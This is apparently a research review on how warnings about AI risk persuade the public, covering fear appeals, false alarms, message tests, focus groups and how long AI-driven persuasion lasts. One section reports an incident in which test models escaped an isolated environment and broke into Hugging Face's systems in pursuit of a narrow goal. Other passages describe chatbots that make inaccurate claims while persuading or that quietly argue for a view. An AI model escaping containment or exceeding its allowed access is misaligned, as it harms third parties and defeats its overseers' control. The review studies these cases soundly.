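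Evidence from the 1980s is mixed. Powell argues that economic troubles such as unemployment shaped how Americans felt about nuclear war. But fear of nuclear war peaked in 1982, when American unemployment reached its highest level since the Great Depression. If worry about jobs had crowded out fear of nuclear war, that fear should have been low that year.

People's attention may be more limited than their worry. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before *The Day After* aired and 232 afterward. Watching it made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern, but it did not change how important they thought nuclear war was compared with inflation, unemployment, crime or American military involvement abroad. A film can therefore make people more likely to think of a subject without making their other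 concerns seem less important by comparison.

Researchers have studied **false alarms** most for tornadoes, since about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado in the area. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

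Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* Across four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they would take shelter. Residents also overestimated the warnings' accuracy. People may not act as they say they would, so the casualty figures deserve more weight. But those figures are only correlations, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

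Losing some trust in a source after a false alarm is reasonable, and Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much trust to lose. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is reliable. The forecaster predicts a disaster by the end of the year. Clara thinks a reliable forecaster would be wrong about this 30% of the time and an unreliable one 90% of the time. If no disaster happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so her confidence that the forecaster is reliable should fall from 50% to 25%.

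If the forecaster had instead given a 10% chance of disaster by 2100, a listener would learn almost nothing from a quiet year, because one would be nearly certain whether or not the forecaster was reliable.

Nuclear war is an example of a disaster that people long expected and that never came. In one poll in late 1981, three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years, according to Overpeck. These expectations were declining by the time the film appeared, which could reflect failed predictions, weariness or changes in world events. Over a longer period, Fiske found people's beliefs remarkably stable. In the early 1950s, the average person saw a 50% chance of another world war, which most assumed would be nuclear. Three decades without one lowered that expectation only somewhat. Fiske also reports that the average person thought a nuclear war within ten years fairly unlikely.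 This is hard to reconcile with the 1981 poll, and the difference may be another effect of how pollsters asked the question.

**Message fatigue** is the hardest of the four to demonstrate, because researchers must show that repetition itself caused the loss of interest. Kim and Cohen (2017) divide it into a sense of having heard too much, a sense that the messages are all the same, exhaustion, and boredom. A high school student quoted by Overpeck described it fairly well when he said that he and his friends had talked about *The Day After* for a few days and then tired of it.

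People did not tire of all the advice they heard during the pandemic. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick and colleagues, 2021) tracked 14 countries and found that physical distancing declined somewhat over 2020, while mask wearing increased. Governments repeated the advice on both, and the two behaviours differed mainly in how burdensome they were. Daniel and colleagues' experiment, with only 37 people, is also slight evidence against the idea that repeated exposure numbs people. The film seemed to raise the activists' anxiety as much as the other participants', although the activists had presumably heard far more about nuclear war.

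### What warnings about AI have in common with these cases

Most people who hear warnings about AI can't see what they could do about the danger, which was also the main disadvantage of *The Day After*. The nuclear freeze at least had a name, a clear demand and the support of about three in four Americans. Soares asks governments to stop the development of superintelligence, other specialists want more research on making AI safe, and some companies propose regulating themselves. Most people did nothing for the freeze, so a warning with several competing remedies will probably lead to even less action.

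Bigsby and Albarracín's findings suggest that campaigners should say more about why their remedy would work. But whether a halt to AI development would work is as disputed as the danger itself. Health campaigners can truthfully say in a leaflet that the tetanus vaccine protects people, but a similar promise in a leaflet about AI might persuade more people while leaving them worse informed.

It may help to ask for an action that people can complete. In October 1983, three weeks before the film, the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in a Sunday newspaper supplement that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet. A box beside the article, headed "SOMETHING YOU CAN DO", asked readers to write to Reagan and to Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader. Powell points out that this remedy poorly matched the scale of the disaster. But fear appeals work better for one-time actions, such as writing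 a letter.

The timing of AI catastrophe is uncertain, and if a decade passes without one, only forecasters who named a date within it will have raised a false alarm. Laypeople may not make that distinction, especially if they hear every forecaster described as an "expert warning of doom". One missed date could then damage the credibility of forecasters who never gave one.

It is reasonable to be bored when a campaigner makes the same argument for the tenth time. But a warning about something new and dangerous that an AI system has done contains new evidence, even if it sounds like the last warning. Message fatigue would be harmful if it stopped people from listening closely enough to notice the difference.

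Nearly all the AI studies covered so far show people a single text, video or lecture, so they cannot detect fatigue from repeated warnings. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to receive either a warning about AI or an article on another subject every week for two months, then give everyone the same new warning about a real incident. They could base questions about fatigue on the four components described by So, Kim and Cohen. Offering people a choice between reading more about AI risk and reading something else would be a better measure, since people who are avoiding a subject may not admit it. Half the warnings could carry new evidence and half could repeat the old argument, which would show whether people tire of the subject or only of the repetition.

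## Message tests: distant catastrophe, present harm and a real incident

Campaigners who fear that talk of extinction will scare or bore people can talk about more immediate concerns instead. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which subjects would best get people to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and showed them online to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

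This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could give every danger a high rating.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came third with middling scores, ahead of inequality and mental health, and existential risk came last overall. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that it did worst in every group.

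Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance differences between respondents probably had little effect on the ranking. The choice of messages matters more, because only three sentences represent each theme. One mental health message, in which someone calls AI a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered its theme's average. People picked the theme's other messages as best about as often as worst.

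The scores also only compare the messages with each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Without a control group, the test can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. The researchers also didn't observe whether anyone acted. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected that worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme may therefore lead to less action than its winning score suggests.

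### Mobilising people and informing them

The four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They say openly that they believe the existential risk is real, want governments to regulate AI, and are looking for subjects that will make the public demand regulation. They hope that laws prompted by nearer harms, such as compulsory safety tests and independent audits, will also protect people from catastrophe. They concede that campaigning on nearer harms might achieve only something like age limits on chatbots.

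The test does not measure whether the messages leave people with accurate beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, so they think vivid stories of present harm, such as suicides linked to chatbots, are useful for a campaign "regardless of how common they may be". Such stories may be good for getting attention, but they could leave people with a less accurate idea of how often the harm happens.

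Campaigners have already used the results. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the roughly 300 people who joined PauseAI's London protest about extinction risk in February 2026 with the more than 1,800 who signed a small-town Pennsylvania petition that stopped a planned data centre. But signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest, and the petitioners wanted one local decision, while the protesters wanted something no single government can deliver. The difference in numbers may reflect how achievable each goal seemed as much as how people respond to warnings about extinction.

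### Why extinction might persuade so few people

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological explanations but admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

One possible explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. But weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and that theme came third. In the researchers' own search data, suicides linked to AI drew far more interest than extinction by AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues' review of fear appeals also found no support for the predictions it tested about messages that mention death.

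Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. To test this, researchers would have to compare a warning that depends on rapid growth with one that does not, but Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages on different themes.

The results best fit the remaining explanation, that people engage with information they can relate to themselves. Most people know what it is like to need a job or worry about a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Still, people without children ranked the children's messages second, and people over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to both leading themes, although many of them have presumably retired. Both groups may simply care what happens to other people.

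*The Day After* doesn't fit these explanations easily, because Trippenbach and colleagues count the film as a success. They argue that nuclear war was less abstract in 1983, when many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But the film may have had little success, since most studies found that it changed how much people thought about nuclear war but not their policy views.

A simpler possibility is that many people don't believe the claim. Rethink Priorities asked Americans who rejected the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority to explain why. According to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 23.4% of them dismissed the idea that AI would cause extinction. Others thought that different problems mattered more or that AI was not a threat yet. Someone who finds extinction very unlikely could prefer a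 petition about jobs for that reason, without trying to avoid the thought of death.

### Replacing warnings with an incident

If disbelief is the obstacle, evidence should help more than changing the subject. Focus groups run in 2026 by Engagious, a firm that tests messages for clients, offer some support for this. Engagious held one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people rate a script continuously as they listen.

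Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that covered present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then future catastrophe, then regulation. In the first round, the argument about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

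For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real event. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that models it was testing for hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, had got out of an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal".

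Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer treated future dangers as scaremongering afterward. It concludes that the revised story works with men and women of both ideologies.

That conclusion goes further than the design allows. Engagious doesn't report the group sizes or name any sponsor, and it had no control group. It also changed several things between scripts. In the second, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The main change combined two, because Engagious added the incident and dropped the executives. Conservatives may have disliked the executives, although party loyalty is a poor explanation when one of them is Musk, a prominent supporter of Republicans. Randomly assigning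 people to four groups that see the warnings, the incident, both or neither would separate the two effects.

Engagious also tested an opposing, optimistic script, which it says was full of weak arguments. Participants didn't believe the script's claims about longer lives and abundant food. A stronger opponent would have pointed out that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, and nobody knows how persuasive the story would have been after that reply.

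A dial also records what people feel while they listen, and those feelings may fade before the session ends. In the *UK Compass* study, which included dial tests of five policy messages, those that offered hope without naming anyone responsible did well in the moment but "collapsed on reflection".

### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

In the first round, participants supported all six of the policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

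- government testing of AI systems for risks
- compulsory reporting of incidents by AI companies
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

Conservatives accepted these specific rules more readily than the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.

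People have good reasons to support such rules without believing that AI could end humanity. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick argues that supporting incident reports, audits and liability rules requires only the belief that AI companies are ordinary firms that cut corners. Strong support for regulation in polls is therefore a poor guide to how likely people think a catastrophe is. Campaigners who only want the rules may not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction.

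### Writing a story about one's own life

Engagious made a distant danger more believable with a real event. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make distant dangers feel closer with invented events. Their experiments were not about AI risk, but they test the idea of a missing personal reference point more directly than the message test does.

Participants first described their circumstances. An AI system used these details to write the opening of a story about their future, which they continued for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts daily life.

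For comparison, the researchers randomly assigned other participants either to read a story by an expert on the same subject or to use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Subject | Compared with reading the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels | Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
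| | Satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| | Satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The gains in closeness are consistent but not very surprising, since one question was whether people could clearly imagine how cuts to science funding might affect them, and they had just spent six minutes imagining this.

Policy attitudes changed much less on science funding than on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. However, the two experiments also used different policy questions. In the science experiment, people who knew little about the subject shifted by 0.32 standard deviations compared with readers of the expert's story, while those who knew more hardly shifted. The newcomers at the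 Harvard lecture also shifted most. AI gets plenty of news coverage, so a story about extinction might change attitudes as little as the one about science funding did, except among people who have never heard the arguments.

Vivid detail also made the stories harder for some people to believe. The 14-month wait was the second most common theme both in what participants said had worked and in what they said hadn't. One person found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own difficulties that they stopped thinking about the policy. A story about an AI takeover would be at least as prone to both problems.

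Ashkinaze and colleagues measured the effects immediately after the task, so they may have been brief. They also warn that the tool could make manufactured risks feel personally relevant. Like *The Day After*, the satellite story could inform people about the consequences of an attack but not its likelihood. Some participants realised for the first time that their card payments depend on satellites. The studies didn't measure how probable participants thought an attack was, so they can't show whether people also came to think, without evidence, that it was more likely.

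### What one incident is evidence for

The Hugging Face incident was real, so it can be evidence about AI in a way that an invented story cannot. People who change their minds after hearing about it may be reasoning well, depending on which belief they change.

Klonick describes three interpretations of the incident. Enthusiasts saw proof of how capable the models are, people worried about existential risk saw proof of how dangerous they are, and some security specialists saw a company that had failed to contain its own test. The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can break into another company's computers without anyone telling them to, and good evidence that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because accidents like this could happen whether or not companies learn from them. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *What if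 We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (2026), compares the test to crashing cars after removing the seatbelts and airbags.

How much the incident should raise someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on why the estimate was low. Suppose Dora and Emil both put the risk at 5%. Dora thinks catastrophe could happen only if AI systems did harmful things that nobody asked for. She gives that a 20% chance, and thinks it would lead to catastrophe a quarter of the time. Emil has always assumed that AI systems would behave this way, but trusts people to keep them under control. If the news convinces Dora that AI systems do behave this way, her estimate should rise to 25%. Emil has learned nothing new about AI systems, so his estimate should stay near 5% unless the failure to contain the test reduces his trust in people. Many of the conservatives in the first round may have been like Dora,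 in which case a large change would have been reasonable.

The source matters too. Klonick thinks OpenAI's apology doubled as an advertisement for the power of its models, so a listener could discount the account as they might discount an executive's warning. But Hugging Face had reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI system days earlier, without knowing whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and a victim's report is harder to dismiss as marketing.

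Vivid stories can mislead people when they fill in the parts they weren't told. Participants in the second round mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the script had brought up Hollywood. The machines in *Terminator* set out to destroy humanity, whereas OpenAI's models were apparently trying to do well on a test. The incident supports Soares's argument that AI systems can cause harm while pursuing a poor stand-in for what people want, but it isn't evidence that they hate anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of human-like descriptions of AI, suggests that such language may make speculative AI agents more vivid, but notes that researchers have yet to establish its effect.

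One memorable case is also poor evidence of how often such things happen. On 28 July, OpenAI reported that its review had found nothing else as severe, but that its models had got into a few accounts on other services during this and other tests. Nobody can calculate a rate from this without the total number of tests, but a listener who heard these findings would still have a better idea of how common the behaviour is than one who heard only a longer, more frightening account of the break-in.

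## What remains weeks later

Dial tests and most of the AI experiments described so far measured people's opinions within minutes of their hearing an argument. A change of mind that is gone by the next day can't affect how somebody votes or what they tell their friends. Researchers working on other subjects have retested the same people weeks or months later, and their results give some idea of how much of a change of mind about AI might last.

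Persistence is the share of an immediate change that remains at a later follow-up. For example, if a warning raises people's average estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 10 points and the effect is 4 points a month later, persistence is 40%. Researchers need a control group at both times to calculate this, because people go on hearing about the subject after the experiment.

| | Before | Right after | A month later |
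|---|---|---|---|
| Read a warning | 20% | 32% | 29% |
| Read about gardening | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| Effect of the warning | | 10 points | 4 points |

Using the first row alone, where 9 points of a 12-point rise remained (75%), would overstate how much of the warning's effect persisted. The gardening readers' estimates also rose by 3 points during the month, perhaps because of the news, and the warning did not cause that rise.

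Someone who raised their estimate of the risk from AI because of good evidence should, in principle, keep the new estimate after forgetting the details, until they learn something else. When an effect fades, people may have overstated their change at first to please the researcher, or they may have heard opposing arguments since. A few may have decided that the speaker's charm had swayed them more than the evidence, in which case returning to their earlier estimate was an improvement.

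### Reading an article

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested five opinion pieces in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. One, by Rand Paul, moved both Republicans and Democrats towards a flat tax. The others criticised spending on new railways, defended scientists who doubt alarming claims about the climate, proposed vouchers for veterans' health care and praised Wall Street. The researchers randomly assigned 3,571 people from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to read one of the articles or none. They asked everyone about all five subjects straight away, then after 10 and 30 days, without showing the articles again. Of the original group, 84% answered the second survey and 69% the third.

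Right after reading, people had moved an average of 0.52 standard deviations towards the writer's view, according to *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the article. About half of this effect remained after 10 days. The effect hardly changed between day 10 and day 30, though the researchers had expected it to keep shrinking.

One explanation for this pattern is that half of the first change was politeness, or arguments still fresh in readers' minds, and the rest was a real change of opinion. Politeness is unlikely to explain what remained, because the second survey came ten days later and, for half the participants, included an unrelated experiment meant to distract them from their earlier answers or what the researchers might want. Each article also changed views on its own subject and barely affected views on the other four, so readers had not simply become more sympathetic to free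 markets.

Coppock and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,181 policy professionals, such as journalists, congressional staff and bankers. The average effect was smaller, at 0.28 standard deviations, and again about half of it remained after ten days. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, paid the online participants. Two of the three researchers worked there and its scholars wrote four of the articles, though it had agreed to let the researchers publish whatever they found.

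The researchers did not send anyone an opposing article during the month. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) did something similar in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*. They surveyed Americans four times and randomly varied what people read about climate change, and 2,898 people remained in the fourth survey. According to MPR News' *Factual climate change reporting can influence Americans positively, but not for long* (2022), participants first read an accurate science article, and in the second and third surveys they might get another science article, an opinion piece that doubted climate science, or an article about the partisan debate.

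The first article made people's beliefs about climate change more accurate and made them more likely to want government action. Porter called these gains "fleeting" in GW Today's *Study: Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*, and said that articles casting doubt on the science nearly eliminated them. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to reject the scientific consensus after reading such articles.

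People who hear a warning about AI will probably also read, within a few weeks, that the danger is hype. The climate experiment is therefore a closer model for AI than the op-ed experiment, and less than half of a written warning's effect may last.

### Talking to a canvasser or a chatbot

The best-known evidence that a short conversation can have lasting effects is a Miami study that the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published in 2016. Canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes. They mostly listened, and asked voters to remember a time when other people had judged them for being different. Broockman and Kalla reported that these conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people, and that the effect was still there three months later. The method, which campaigners call deep canvassing, needs a trained person at every door, so it is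 hard to use on millions of people.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, argue with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. The chatbot summarised the theory in one sentence, and participants rated how sure they were that the sentence was true, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, and participants rated the sentence again. A control group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

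In the first experiment, with 774 believers, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, a reduction of about a fifth. More than a quarter of treated participants ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In a second experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points more in the treatment group.

Costello and colleagues followed up with participants in the first experiment after 10 days and again after two months. Almost all of the effect persisted, because average belief after two months differed by 0.03 points from belief right after the conversation, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. About 14% of participants did not come back, and some of them may have returned to their old beliefs. Even if all of them had, the effect would still be 12.7 points.

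### Why the effect might last

A standard rebuttal may not address the believer's actual reason. Suppose someone thinks the government covered up the Kennedy assassination because of the path of one bullet. An article about the gunman's motives doesn't address that reason, but a chatbot that has read the person's explanation can. The person may then remember the answer the next time they hear about the bullet.

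Costello and colleagues also point to a psychological theory that people keep a new belief longer if they reached it by thinking through arguments than if they were responding to emotion or to who was speaking. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same three researchers tested what the arguments contributed by removing parts of the treatment, in two experiments with 2,193 people. Belief fell by 10.9 points after the standard conversation, but by only 3.8 when the researchers told the model to persuade people without facts or reasoning. Asking the model to inform people rather than persuade them made no clear difference, and neither did warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds. The experiments could not detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so some of these changes may have had small effects.

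These experiments show that facts cause most of the drop in belief. They can't show that facts make the drop last, because participants gave their final ratings right after the conversation.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments in which a chatbot had little evidence to use. Costello, Rabb and colleagues recruited people who already suspected a conspiracy behind an event only days old. One experiment, with 472 people, followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the other, with 1,042 people, followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, belief fell by about 7 points more than in a control group, roughly half the effect for established theories. It also fell by about 6 points more than among people who read a list of 15 checked facts.

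Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution while the facts were unclear and asking people what would support their suspicions. AI catastrophe resembles this case more than it resembles the Kennedy assassination, because the decisive evidence does not exist yet.

The follow-ups to these two experiments asked about new events rather than the original theories, so they can't show how much of the effect persisted. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a man over a second suspected attempt. Among 270 returning participants, those who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the new event. After the Kirk experiment, 872 people answered questions about a shooting at a church in Michigan, and the conversation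 had made no difference to their suspicions. Those who had talked to the chatbot were about 3 points less inclined to believe other popular conspiracy theories, but this difference shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for who had come back.

### How much lasts on political questions

Conversations about politics seem to have less lasting effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities, studied this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between 36% and 42% of that effect remained, or about 3 to 4 points.

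A smaller test gave a somewhat higher figure. As part of *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The chatbot that praised social media improved opinions of it by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101, or 60% of the original.

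| What people read or discussed | Time of follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper op-ed | 10 and 30 days | About half |
| A political issue, with an AI that argued for one side | One month | 36–42% |
| Social media, with an AI that praised it | Three weeks | About 60% |
| Their own conspiracy theory, with an AI that argued against it | Two months | Nearly all |

Tailoring alone doesn't explain why the conspiracy dialogues stand out, since a chatbot arguing about politics can also reply to whatever a person says. In some conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues even gave the model the person's own explanation of their view beforehand, and this never added more than one point.

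How long a change of mind lasts may depend on the subject. Whether the Moon landing was a hoax is a question of fact, and someone who has learned the answer may not hear a new argument about it for years. Opinions on taxes or immigration depend partly on values, and people hear arguments about them every week. The probability of an AI catastrophe is also a question of fact, but it concerns the future, and the news is full of arguments about it. A layperson's change of mind about AI will therefore probably fade more like a change in political opinion than a change in belief about the Moon landing.

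People may also become less sure without changing sides. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no evidence that the AI could strengthen a view. Confidence rose after the Harvard lecture, but nobody checked later whether the increase lasted.

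### Whether a conversation beats a page of text

A live conversation takes campaigners more effort than a leaflet, and the studies disagree on whether the extra effort is worthwhile. The table shows how far people's views moved on scales of 0 to 100, compared with a control group.

| Subject and model | One message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| British political issues, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| British political issues, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
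| The person's own conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 | 10.3 | 13.1 |

The first two rows come from Hackenburg and colleagues, who are confident that a conversation is more persuasive than a single message. The third comes from Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts*, where the gap could be due to chance. In all three, a single message had between two-thirds and four-fifths of the effect of a conversation.

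Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear gain from conversation at all in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another, with 1,819, on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's opinion in one of four ways:

- a general message
- a message adapted to the person's background and beliefs
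- a six-turn argument
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI drew out the person's own reasons to change

The messages and conversations typically moved people by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was often the least effective, and it had no clear effect on views about immigration.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If a conversation moved people by 4 points in this study and a single message had two-thirds of that effect, the gap would be about 1.3 points. The researchers could reliably detect only gaps larger than about 1.5 points. However, the single messages sometimes did slightly better than the conversations, so the study is still evidence against conversations having a large advantage.

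The conversations were also longer in the British study, averaging nine minutes, compared with a few minutes at most in the American one. The persuasive message in the British study was only 200 words long. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people moved about 0.3 points further for each extra checkable claim the model made. A conversation may therefore be more persuasive mainly because it gives the model room to say more. A long article with the same claims would be a fairer comparison.

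### Eight weeks of hints

In all of these experiments, people had agreed to read or discuss something that researchers had chosen. AI is a strong persuader under those conditions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le found that leading models changed opinions more than standard campaign advertisements did. Most people never have such a conversation outside an experiment.

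Velez and colleagues built a chatbot like the commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some of the voters to a version that quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For eight weeks, this version added an argument whenever one fit naturally into a conversation about money, work or the economy. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which the AI openly argued against their view.

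The eight weeks of hints moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the hints had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations and the conversation had an effect of 0.36.

Part of the gap exists because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had seen it mention basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to discuss. Even then, 40% never saw an argument. But among people who did see one, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation about basic income, compared with 212 in the open argument.

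Timing also favoured the open conversation, because people gave their opinions immediately after it. If its effect had faded to 40% of its initial size, as in the British study, about 8 of the 21 points would have been left after a month, still far more than the hints achieved. The covert effect may have faded too. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. These people were not randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive.

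Repeating the arguments did not make them much more persuasive. The effect did not grow over the weekly surveys. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for arguments heard more than twice as many as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Some users also noticed the attempts to persuade them, and they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it than the control group.

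Most people come across the idea of AI catastrophe as a passing remark in a news story or a podcast about something else, which is closer to the hints than to the open conversation. The Harvard audience and the readers of the "Doomsday" packet gave the subject their full attention, so their changes of mind are probably a poor guide to what months of ordinary news coverage would do, even if those changes didn't fade.

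### Lasting beliefs can be wrong

An argument's accuracy does not determine how long its effect lasts. Half of the effect of one-sided opinion pieces remained after a month, while the accurate beliefs people gained from climate science articles faded.

In the British study, the methods that made AI more persuasive generally made it less accurate. An automated fact-checker, which the researchers compared with professional human fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims across all conversations as accurate. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as possible. But under that instruction, only 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive methods would move opinion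 by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, so a listener would hear six or seven inaccurate ones, compared with about one in the average condition.

False claims do not necessarily persuade people better than true ones. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model told to use many facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

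The conspiracy dialogues of 2024 were much more accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims by the model true and one misleading. In the Kirk experiment, by contrast, the model wrongly told people in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered. In 1.2% of cases in the 2024 dialogues, participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on mind control. Their belief did not clearly fall, and the difference from the other participants was statistically significant.

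There are far fewer reliable facts about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about the Moon landing or the Kennedy assassination, so a chatbot or campaigner under pressure to persuade might run out of them sooner. The listener would have trouble noticing, because few laypeople can check claims about how AI systems behave in training.

A skilled persuader can also argue for the wrong side. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and told the model to argue either for or against the theory. A version of the model without its usual safeguards was as effective at raising belief as at lowering it.

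Being convinced by such a chatbot is therefore almost no evidence that its conclusion is true, as was the case for the layperson at the lecture. The facts it gives may still be good evidence if the listener can check them. Two months later, though, the listener is likely to remember the conclusion better than the facts, and may hold it just as firmly if the facts were wrong.

### Following up an argument about AI

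A study of how long changes of opinion about AI last would need to survey people several times and use a much larger sample than a study of immediate effects.

A randomised version of the Harvard lecture would need about 90 people per group to detect a 6-point rise immediately afterwards. If 40% of the rise persisted, 2.4 points would remain after a month, and detecting that would take about 530 people per group. If 69% of participants returned for the follow-up, as in the op-ed experiment, researchers would have to recruit about 770 per group. These figures are probably too low, because people's answers vary more over a month than over an hour. The short texts in the AI Impacts poll raised estimates by only 1.3 points, so testing whether that effect lasts would take more than 11,000 people per group. Researchers should therefore start with a lecture, a long article or a conversation.

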